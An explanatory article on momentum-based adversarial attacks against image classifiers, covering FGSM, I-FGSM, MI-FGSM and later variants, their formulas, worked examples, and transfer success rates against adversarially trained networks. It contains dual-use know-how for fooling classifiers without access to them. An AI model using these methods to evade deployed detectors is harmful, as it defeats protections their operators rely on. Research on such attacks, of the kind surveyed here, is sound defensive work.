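# Momentum-based adversarial attacks and the weakness of adversarially trained models to black-box transfer

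## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, changed slightly within a set limit so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score as the label. An attacker who shifts the pixel values in the right pattern can change the label while the picture looks the same to a person.

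The vulnerability of machine learning models to adversarial examples is older than deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites 2004 work on fooling spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, demonstrated the vulnerability in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They also found that many images that fooled one network fooled others, even networks with a different number of layers or a separate set of training images. An attacker therefore does not need access to the target model. It can be enough to compute the changes to an image on a similar model and try the result on the target.

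Momentum-based attacks produce adversarial examples that more often fool models other than the one used to create them. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced these attacks, which won both attack contests at that year's NIPS machine-learning conference. The paper also showed that the resulting images sometimes fooled networks trained specifically to resist adversarial examples.

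### The attacker's problem

In mathematical form, the attacker looks for the altered image that does the most damage within the limit:

$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and x′ is the altered image. J is the loss, which training reduces. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so raising the loss means lowering the probability of the correct class. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change.

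A colour pixel consists of three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. With a budget of ε = 16, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and a value of 5 anywhere from 0 to 21, since values can't go below zero. That is about 6% of the full range in either direction. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 16/255. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour image up to the limit at once.

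The limit of 16 comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which went no higher because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) follows RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, in using a stricter limit of 4/255. This keeps a pixel value of 120 between 116 and 124, and results under it are not comparable with results under the limit of 16.

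A per-pixel limit is a convention for measuring attacks, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) say in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that resisting attacks within this limit is not an end goal for security. Real attackers can ignore the limit. In one case that NIST describes, people trying to get past a commercial phishing-page detector cropped, masked or blurred their images.

### One step or many

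Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a way to find such images with little computation and argued why it should work. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No single value changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size does very little on average, because its changes are unrelated to the weights and mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

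Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies it to the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The term ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1 according to its sign (or 0, where the gradient is exactly zero). Almost every pixel value therefore changes by the full budget, so with ε = 16, a value of 120 becomes either 104 or 136.

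One large step relies on the gradient at the original photograph remaining a good guide 16 units away, and in a deep network it often is not. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore took small steps and computed a fresh gradient after each. They named this the basic iterative method; most later papers write I-FGSM:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x'_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)\big)\Big\}$$

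The image after t steps is $x'_t$, and α is the step size. The Clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, which for ε = 16 meant 20 steps. Dong and colleagues fix the number of steps T and set α = ε/T, so that the total change cannot exceed ε. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, still uses their ten steps of 1.6 as its standard setting. Steps of 1.6 leave fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot hold, and Wang and colleagues advise researchers to save attacked images as real files before testing them, which several studies have not done.

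Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure as I-FGSM, but it often starts from a random point within the perturbation limit. MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM by stepping along the sign of the accumulated gradients instead of the latest one.

As written, these attacks are all non-targeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label, so the plus sign before the step becomes a minus. The distinction matters on ImageNet, the dataset of photographs in a thousand categories used in most of this research, because some categories are so similar that a non-targeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To produce more meaningful mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability.

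### What the attacker knows

Computing these gradients requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has them is in the white-box setting, which NIST notes is mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. An attacker without them is in the black-box setting and has two options.

One way to attack a black-box model is to send it images and learn from its outputs. These query attacks are score-based if the target returns confidence scores or logits (the raw class scores before they become probabilities), and decision-based if it returns only a label. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries, but the target's operator can log all of them.

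A transfer attack needs no queries to the target model. The attacker runs FGSM or I-FGSM on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and passes the resulting images to the target. (Some papers call these the "substitute" and "victim" models.) In an early demonstration by Kurakin and colleagues, a phone app recognised a printed photo of a washing machine but mislabelled altered prints of it, although they had built the attack without access to the app's model. Djilani and colleagues also test hybrid methods, which start with surrogates and then refine the result with queries.

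Black-box transfer attacks vary in how much the attacker knows about the target. The surrogate can be a public model or one that the attacker trains on the target's outputs, which is known as model extraction. In the ImageNet experiments, the surrogate and target have usually been trained on the same images. An outsider could not rely on having the same data, and under NIST's definitions an attacker with data like the target's is in a grey-box position, between white-box and black-box.

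### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to put adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small scale in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues made it affordable by using FGSM, with equal weight on the clean and the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then stated the aim as a single min-max problem:

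$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The new symbols are θ, the model's weights; δ, the change to the image, so that x + δ is the earlier x′; and 𝔼, the average over images and their labels. The inner part of the formula is the attacker's problem of finding, for each image, the allowed change that produces the highest loss. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked images, which chooses the weights that make the average of those worst losses as small as possible. In practice, the developer alternates between the two by attacking a batch of images using the current weights, taking one training step on the result, and starting again with the new weights.

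Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack. Single-step adversarial training uses one gradient step, which adds one gradient computation per batch. Multi-step adversarial training uses an iterative attack, and ten steps add ten gradient computations per batch.

The choice of attack used in training affects robustness as well as computing time. If the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause, is low, then no allowed change can fool the model on that image. But an attack may miss the most damaging change. When a one-step attack finds only low losses during training, the model may have become robust, or the attack may have stopped working on it, and the training loss looks the same in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues showed that single-step training can make the attack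 ineffective without making the model robust, a form of gradient masking. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples crafted on other, fixed models.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that using iterative examples in ImageNet training brought no benefit for the extra computation. Mądry and colleagues did succeed with multi-step training, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain very small images. The resistant ImageNet networks available in 2017 therefore used single-step training or its ensemble variant. Multi-step training reached ImageNet about two years later.

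### Two ways of counting success

Researchers in this field mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the target model misclassifies. They disagree about which images to count. Dong and colleagues first selected 1,000 photographs that all of their models classified correctly, so that the attack caused every later error. Wang and colleagues divide the number of misclassified images by the number of attacked images, which can include images that the target would have misclassified anyway.

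An attack's success rate can be much higher if it includes images the model already mislabeled before the attack. An ordinary Inception v3, a Google network that appears in much of this work, mislabels about 22% of clean ImageNet test images, so an attack that did nothing would score 22% against it if those images were counted. Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on clean images, which raises this baseline for the models being tested for robustness. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, FGSM scores 40.0% against an adversarially trained network, I-FGSM 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%. Attacks this different should not score within a point of each other, so the model probably mislabeled most of those images before the attack.

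Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's predicted label for an image, whether or not the original label was correct. Papers on defences tend to report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of images the model still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy also depends on clean accuracy, so one can convert it directly into a success rate only if the model makes no mistakes on clean images.

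### The puzzle of 2017

In their ImageNet study, Kurakin and colleagues found that attacks that were stronger on the surrogate transferred less well to the target. Their most powerful iterative attack, which aimed at the least likely class, fooled the network it was computed on more than 99% of the time, compared with only about two thirds for FGSM. Yet the FGSM images transferred best and those from the iterative attack worst.

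How much better FGSM transfers than its iterative variants depends on which images are counted. Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Among images that fooled the surrogate, 56% transferred for FGSM, 46% for plain I-FGSM and 13% for the least-likely-class version. When they counted every attacked image, the target's error rates were 52%, 51% and 32%. The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM shrank from 10 percentage points to 1, partly because I-FGSM fools its own surrogate more often, so the first count excludes fewer of its images.

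The effect was not an artifact of how errors were counted. The least-likely-class attack does badly under both counts, and its 32% is not far above the error rate of such a network with no attack. I-FGSM also falls behind FGSM again, by 17% to 28%, under the laxer test of whether the right label is missing from the model's top five guesses. Newer measurements show the same pattern. With a ResNet-50 network as surrogate, Wang and colleagues report that I-FGSM fools the surrogate on 99.6% of images and FGSM on 49.2%, but on a different network, VGG-16, I-FGSM drops to 36.5% and FGSM reaches 54.6%.

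Kurakin and colleagues suspected that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's particular weights, but did not investigate. They concluded that attackers without access to a model should use single-step methods. They also concluded that their own adversarially trained network had some indirect protection in the black-box setting, because the iterative attacks that easily defeated it in the white-box setting rarely transferred. That protection depended on nobody finding an iterative attack that transferred well, and Dong and colleagues added momentum to I-FGSM to create one.

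## The momentum iterative attack step by step

Momentum is much older than adversarial examples and comes from numerical optimisation, the search for the lowest or highest point of a function by repeated small moves. Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, studied methods that compute each new point from several earlier points instead of only the latest one. He noted that methods using only the latest point are simple but often very slow, and that using a few earlier points can speed them up substantially for only slightly more work.

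### Momentum in optimisation

Gradient descent, the standard method without memory, moves a small distance against the current gradient at each step. Polyak's version, now known as the heavy-ball method, keeps a running total of past gradients and moves against that total. Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, writes it in two lines, given here with this field's usual symbols:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu\, v_t + \nabla f(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, v_{t+1}$$

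The function to minimise is f, the current point is w, and α is the step size. The running total v is the velocity, and μ sets how much of the old velocity is kept at each step. Gradient descent always moves in the steepest downhill direction, while momentum makes the point move like a heavy ball rolling downhill.

The difference shows in a long, narrow valley. Most of the gradient there points across the valley and reverses whenever a step crosses the floor. A much smaller part points along the floor and keeps its direction. If μ is 0.9, a gradient component that stays at +1 builds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 10. A component that alternates between +1 and −1 approaches about 0.53 in size, because successive terms partly cancel. The ball therefore picks up speed along the valley and loses most of its side-to-side motion.

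Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) quantified the speedup from momentum in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*. If the function curves R times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest, Polyak's method can reach a given accuracy near a minimum in √R times fewer steps than gradient descent. For R = 100, that is a tenth of the steps. They also showed that well-tuned momentum could train deep networks that researchers had thought too hard for simple gradient methods, and momentum is now standard in training.

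Momentum can also make a method overshoot the minimum. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a related accelerated method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. In a narrow two-dimensional valley, the method first came within the required accuracy after 107 steps, but it kept overshooting the lowest point and stayed within that accuracy only from step 381. Gradient descent, run with a larger step size, reached that accuracy at step 149 and stayed within it.

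Dong and colleagues added momentum to I-FGSM because they believed it would steer the search away from images that fool only the surrogate model. The attack didn't need to be faster, since I-FGSM already fools its own surrogate on nearly every image within ten steps.

### The algorithm

MI-FGSM takes the same inputs as I-FGSM, plus a decay factor μ. It starts from the original image with an empty total, so x′₀ = x and g₀ = 0, and sets the step size to α = ε/T. It then repeats two updates T times:

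$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Each step has two updates. The first computes the gradient at the current image, scales it to a standard size and adds it to a decayed sum of the earlier gradients. The second moves each pixel value up or down by α, according to the sign of its entry in the new sum. The image after the last step is the adversarial example.

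The step size of ε/T keeps every change within the budget, as in the version of I-FGSM that Dong and colleagues use. The attack can still push a very dark or very bright pixel outside the range that an image file can hold. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the report on the 2017 contests, therefore gives a version that clips the result to this range at every step.

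The sign function makes MI-FGSM's use of momentum unusual. In the heavy-ball method, gradients that agree lengthen the steps, which gives the method its extra speed. In MI-FGSM every step has the same length, so the accumulated gradients determine only the direction in which each pixel value moves. A pixel value whose entry in the accumulated total is 0.01 moves as far as one whose entry is 5.

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, object to both the sign step and the step size on theoretical grounds. Steps along the sign of a gradient can fail to converge even on simple, well-behaved functions. Tying the step size to the number of steps, T, also forces the attacker to choose T in advance, since stopping a ten-step attack after five steps uses only half of the budget. Tao and colleagues replaced the sign with a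 scaling based on the recent size of each entry in the accumulated gradient, and proved that their version converges on such functions. The practical benefit was small. With a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-34 surrogate, their attack fooled Inception v3 on 38.4% of images, against 36.8% for MI-FGSM.

Momentum adds almost no computation. Like I-FGSM, MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, but it also stores an extra array the size of the image. In a timing test by Tao and colleagues, ten steps took 20.7 seconds with I-FGSM and 20.9 seconds with MI-FGSM.

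### Why the gradient is normalised

The L1 norm below the fraction line is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it turns gradients of (3, −2) and (0.03, −0.02) into the same vector, (0.6, −0.4). I-FGSM does not need this step because the sign function discards the gradient's size. MI-FGSM adds gradients from different steps before it takes the sign, so without the division, larger gradients would count for more.

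Dong and colleagues noticed that the size of the gradient varied greatly between steps. The cross-entropy loss partly explains this. If the model gives the correct class a probability p, the loss changes with that class's logit at a rate of 1 − p. The rate is 0.01 when p is 0.99, as it may be at the start of an attack, and rises to 0.99 once the attack has pushed p down to 0.01. Without normalisation, gradients from the later steps could be around a hundred times larger than the first ones, and the most recent gradients would make up nearly all of the accumulated total.

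The choice of the L1 norm is not important. Dong and colleagues remark that any measure of size would do.

### What the decay factor does

Written out in full, the total at any step is a weighted sum. With ĝ for a normalised gradient:

$$g_t = \hat g_t + \mu\, \hat g_{t-1} + \mu^2\, \hat g_{t-2} + \dots + \mu^{t-1}\, \hat g_1$$

If μ = 0, only the newest gradient counts and MI-FGSM becomes I-FGSM. If μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago has an eighth of the weight of the newest. If μ = 1, the total is the plain sum of all gradients so far, so at the tenth step all ten gradients have equal weight. If μ is greater than 1, older gradients have more weight than newer ones. With μ = 2, for example, the first gradient has 512 times the weight of the tenth.

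Dong and colleagues use μ = 1, which would be a poor choice in ordinary optimisation. Goh's convergence conditions require μ to be below 1, because at μ = 1 the momentum never decays, like a ball rolling without friction. The attack does not need to converge, because it stops after T steps and the sign function keeps each step the same length however large the accumulated gradient grows.

### A two-pixel example

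This hypothetical example uses an image with two pixel values, a budget of 4 and four steps of size 1, with μ = 1. The normalised gradients at the four steps are (0.6, 0.4), (−0.2, 0.8), (0.4, 0.6) and (−0.1, 0.9), the same for every attack. The table gives the total change to each pixel value after each step.

| Step | Normalised gradient | Change under I-FGSM | Accumulated gradient | Change under MI-FGSM |
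|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.8) | (0, 2) | (0.4, 1.2) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.6) | (1, 3) | (0.8, 1.8) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | (−0.1, 0.9) | (0, 4) | (0.7, 2.7) | (4, 4) |

The second pixel's gradient is always positive, so both attacks raise that pixel at every step. The first pixel's gradient alternates between a fairly large positive value and a small negative one. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the current gradient, so its steps up and down are the same size and the pixel ends where it began. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the accumulated gradient, in which the large positive values outweigh the small negative ones, so it raises the first pixel at all four steps.

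The attack reaches (4, 4) with any μ above one third, so μ does not have to be 1. At μ = 0.3, it still steps down once, at step 2, and ends at (2, 4).

The momentum steps appear to raise the surrogate's loss less than the I-FGSM steps do. Multiplying each step by the current normalised gradient gives an estimate of the increase. I-FGSM gains 1 at every step, the most a step of this size can gain, for a total of 4. MI-FGSM gains 1, 0.6, 1 and 0.8, for a total of 3.4. It makes less immediate progress on the surrogate whenever it moves a pixel against the current gradient.

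The example simplifies by giving both attacks the same gradients, which isolates the effect of the update rule. In a real network, the gradients would differ after the second step because the two attacks have produced different images, (0, 2) and (2, 2).

The example also suggests a drawback of momentum. I-FGSM left the first pixel at its original value, while MI-FGSM changed both pixels by the full amount allowed. Tao and colleagues compared sets of attacked images with the originals using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which rises as the statistics of two sets of images diverge. Under the same per-pixel limit, I-FGSM scored 11.7 and MI-FGSM scored 30.3, so by this measure momentum made the changes easier to detect.

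### When the gradient really does turn

In that example, the gradient for the first pixel was negative only weakly and briefly, so ignoring those changes did little harm. Accumulating gradients hurts the attack when the change of direction lasts. Suppose the attack takes six steps of size 1, and the normalised gradient is (0.5, 0.5) for the first two steps and (−0.3, 0.7) for the remaining four. The first pixel should then increase for the first two steps and decrease for the last four.

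| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel's gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Change under I-FGSM | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Accumulated gradient, μ = 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Change under MI-FGSM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

I-FGSM starts lowering the pixel as soon as the gradient changes sign. MI-FGSM keeps raising it for three more steps, lowers it only at the final step and finishes at 4, even though the recent gradients all pointed towards lowering it. A shorter memory reduces this lag. With μ = 0.5, the attack starts lowering the pixel at step 4 and finishes at 0.

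On a real network the lag may be shorter than this, because the gradient depends on the current image. Sutskever and colleagues point out that when the velocity carries the search somewhere bad, the gradient there tends to point back more strongly. Nesterov's method uses this to correct the velocity sooner, by computing the gradient at the point the current velocity is about to reach.

NI-FGSM, a later attack, adds Nesterov's look-ahead step to MI-FGSM. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the success rate from 57.9% to 66.5% against VGG-16, but only from 37.4% to 38.9% against Inception v3. The lag in MI-FGSM's momentum may therefore reduce transfer somewhat, but the reduction seems small against many targets.

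### Other limits and chosen labels

Replacing the current gradient with the accumulated one works for any iterative attack. Dong and colleagues give a version for a limit on the overall length of the change, the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The total g stays as before, and only the step differs:

$$x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}$$

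Each step now has length α and points along the accumulated gradient, so pixels with larger gradient entries move further. At step 2 of the first example, the accumulated gradient was (0.4, 1.2). The sign step moves both pixels by 1, whereas the L2 step with the same α moves them by about 0.32 and 0.95. Dong and colleagues call this version MI-FGM, without the S for "sign".

For an image with N pixel values, the L2 version of the attack limits the length of the total change to 16√N, which is the length of a change that moves every value by exactly 16. Any image within the per-pixel limit of 16 is also within this limit, but the L2 limit is looser because it lets an attacker move some pixels by much more than 16 if others move by less. Success rates are higher under the L2 limit for every method.

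For a targeted attack towards a chosen label y*, the two updates become:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_t, y^*)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_t, y^*)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = x'_t - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The formula printed by Dong and colleagues omits the gradient symbol from the numerator, evidently by mistake. The same team's winning entry in the targeted contest used a modified rule, described in the competition report. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, then rounded every entry of the total to the nearest whole number and capped it at 2 in either direction. An entry of 0.3 left its pixel value unchanged, an entry of 0.8 moved it by one step, and an entry of 3.1 moved it by two. This allowed five possible moves per pixel value, while the sign function in practice allows two.

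Dong and colleagues did not test targeted attacks from a single surrogate. Earlier work had found that on ImageNet such attacks practically never transfer.

### Results from a single surrogate

The main experiment measured how often adversarial images made on one network fooled six others. Four of the seven networks had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152. The other three had ensemble adversarial training: two versions of Inception v3, labelled ens3 and ens4, and one Inception-ResNet v2.

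Dong and colleagues attacked their 1,000 ImageNet photographs, all of which the seven networks had classified correctly, on each of the four ordinary networks, using FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. The budget was 16, the iterative attacks took ten steps, and μ was 1. These are the success rates, in percent, with Inception v3 as the surrogate:

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate itself) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
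| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

Adding momentum to the iterative attack raised its success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, while its success rate on the surrogate stayed at 100%. With 1,000 images, chance could shift these rates by about three percentage points, far less than the 26-point increase.

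The other three surrogates gave the same ranking. MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all twelve pairs of an ordinary surrogate and a different ordinary target, and in ten of them it at least doubled the rate of I-FGSM. Its highest rate among these pairs was 69.8%, with Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target.

The older rule that iterative attacks transfer worse than FGSM held less consistently. I-FGSM had a higher success rate than FGSM in two of the twelve pairs, both with Inception v3 as the target. I-FGSM reached 35.8% against FGSM's 32.7% with examples crafted on Inception v4, and 37.8% against 32.6% with examples crafted on Inception-ResNet v2. These were also the only two pairs in which adding momentum did not at least double I-FGSM's success rate.

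The success rate also depended on the surrogate. Images made on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 65.6% of the time, but those made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 only 48.8% of the time. ResNet v2-152, the one network outside the Inception family, was the hardest normally trained target to fool from every surrogate.

Against the three ensemble-trained networks, momentum raised success rates by a similar factor, but from a much lower base. The highest success rate from any single surrogate was 26.1%, for images made on Inception-ResNet v2 and tested on the ens3 network. Dong and colleagues called the single-surrogate attack ineffective against these models and got clearly higher rates only by attacking several surrogates at once.

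That ceiling applies to the per-pixel limit. Under the looser L2 limit, the success rate for the same surrogate and target was 62.7%, and MI-FGM's lowest rate on any ensemble-trained network was 33.9%. The one-step L2 attack also did better than its per-pixel counterpart, with rates of 26.2% to 36.6% on these networks, so part of the rise came from the looser limit.

### Decay, steps and budget

Dong and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, always with Inception v3 as the surrogate. They tried values of the decay factor μ from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1, with ten iterations and a perturbation budget of 16. Success against each of the other three ordinary networks rose until μ reached around 1, then fell.

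An attacker who cannot test images on the target could not tune μ this way. But the team won the 2017 contests using μ = 1 in both attacks against defences built by other teams, which is some evidence that the value carries over.

The number of steps had opposite effects on the two iterative attacks. With a single step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are identical to FGSM because there are no earlier gradients to add and the one step uses the whole budget. As the number of steps grew from one to ten, I-FGSM's success against the other networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. On Inception v4, both attacks started at FGSM's success rate of 28.2%, and by ten steps I-FGSM had fallen to 22.8% while MI-FGSM had risen to 48.8%. The effect of more steps on transfer therefore depends on how the attack uses the extra gradients.

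In the third test, the budget ranged from 1 to 40 and the target was ResNet v2-152. The success rates of all three attacks rose roughly linearly with the budget. MI-FGSM's rose fastest, so it could reach a given success rate with a smaller change to the image. The iterative attacks used a fixed step size of 1 and therefore took more steps at larger budgets, so their slopes reflect the number of steps as well as the budget. On the surrogate, FGSM became less effective at large budgets.

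### How the results have held up

Later measurements confirm the advantage over I-FGSM. Tao and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255 and used ResNet-34 as the surrogate. Momentum raised the success rate from 20.6% to 36.8% against Inception v3, and from 13.5% to 26.0% against Swin-T, a vision transformer that did not exist in 2018.

MI-FGSM's advantage over FGSM has been less stable. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, it ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points on ordinary targets. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which uses the same budget and number of steps with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it was 4.6 points against Inception v3 (37.4% for MI-FGSM and 32.8% for FGSM). The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues count images differently and shrink them to 224 by 224 pixels, but the size of the advantage clearly depends on the networks involved.

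MI-FGSM is no longer a strong attack by itself. Wang and colleagues treat it as a baseline and as the default update rule in many newer methods, which change the image or the loss but keep the momentum update. OPS, the strongest image-transformation attack in their comparison, combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. With the same ResNet-50 surrogate and budget, it fooled Inception v3 on 98.7% of images.

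## Why momentum makes adversarial examples transfer better

Adding momentum to I-FGSM roughly doubles its success rate on other ordinary networks and leaves its success rate on the surrogate at almost 100%. Many different altered images within the budget fool the surrogate, and momentum changes which of them the attack reaches. Researchers disagree about why the images reached with momentum fool other models more often. Momentum may keep the attack away from errors that only the surrogate makes, help for the same reasons it helps in training, simply produce larger changes, or make up for a fault in the sign step. Each idea has led to new attacks, and most of the evidence comes from those attacks' success rates.

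### Steadier steps

Adversarial examples transfer because two networks trained on the same task usually draw similar boundaries between classes around a given photograph. The boundaries still differ in places, so a network can have small pockets near the photograph where it gives a wrong label and other networks do not. In the surrogate's loss, such a pocket is a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than anywhere close by. I-FGSM follows the current gradient at every step, so it easily gets stuck in one of these pockets. Dong and colleagues argued that momentum keeps the attack's direction steadier, which carries the image past such pockets.

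Their evidence was a measurement of how much the direction changes between successive steps. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If every entry is +1 or −1, as in a sign step, a similarity of 0.5 means three quarters of the pixel values move the same way in both steps. Dong and colleagues averaged the similarity between steps over 1,000 images attacked on Inception v3 and found that it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

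That result is almost guaranteed, because consecutive totals in MI-FGSM share most of their terms. It does not show that steadiness causes transfer, and other results from the same experiments suggest that steadiness alone is not enough. An attack that reused its first gradient at every step would be perfectly steady, but it would produce exactly the same image as FGSM, which transfers less well than MI-FGSM. Raising the decay factor above 1 should also make the steps steadier, because the oldest gradients then dominate, yet it lowered transfer.

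An attack can also take steadier steps without using gradients from earlier steps. Wang, Yan and Wei (2022), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, averaged the gradients of twelve randomly padded and resized copies of the image at each step. Successive gradients were more similar than in I-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rate on Inception-ResNet v2 rose from 21.9% to 53.8%, compared with 47.9% for MI-FGSM. Combining averaging with momentum gave the steadiest gradients of the four methods they measured and a success rate of 76.1%.

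Steadiness and transfer increased together there, but the random resizing may itself have improved transfer. The DIM attack randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, without averaging over copies. This makes the gradient more variable, yet it raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 37.4% to 57.1% in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues.

### Gradients from nearby points

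The first variants of MI-FGSM kept the accumulated total and changed where the attack computes each gradient. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, introduced NI-FGSM, which first moves the image along the accumulated total and computes the gradient there:

$$\tilde x_t = x'_t + \alpha\,\mu\,g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\tilde x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\tilde x_t, y)\|_1}$$

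The temporary image x̃ serves only for computing the gradient. The attack then takes its usual sign step from x′.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, tested whether looking ahead along the most recent gradient alone works better than looking ahead along the accumulated total. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target, MI-FGSM succeeded on 44.5% of images, NI-FGSM on 51.9% and the version with the most recent gradient on 60.2%. All three used the accumulated total for the step itself, so older gradients seem useful for choosing the step but less useful for choosing where to look ahead.

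Their main attack, EMI-FGSM, samples several points on the same line and averages the gradients:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J\big(x'_t + c_i\,\bar g_{t-1},\; y\big)$$

The attack normalises this average and adds it to the total in place of the single gradient. Wang, Lin and colleagues used eleven points, with the coefficients c spaced evenly from −7 to 7, so the attack samples behind the image as well as ahead of it. The success rate on Inception v4 reached 72.7%. It rose quickly as they increased the number of points to eleven and only slightly after that.

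Sampling points along the accumulated total gave clearly lower transfer than sampling along the last gradient. Sampling at random around the image also did worse on ordinary networks, but slightly better on adversarially trained ones. The direction of sampling therefore matters as well as the number of gradients.

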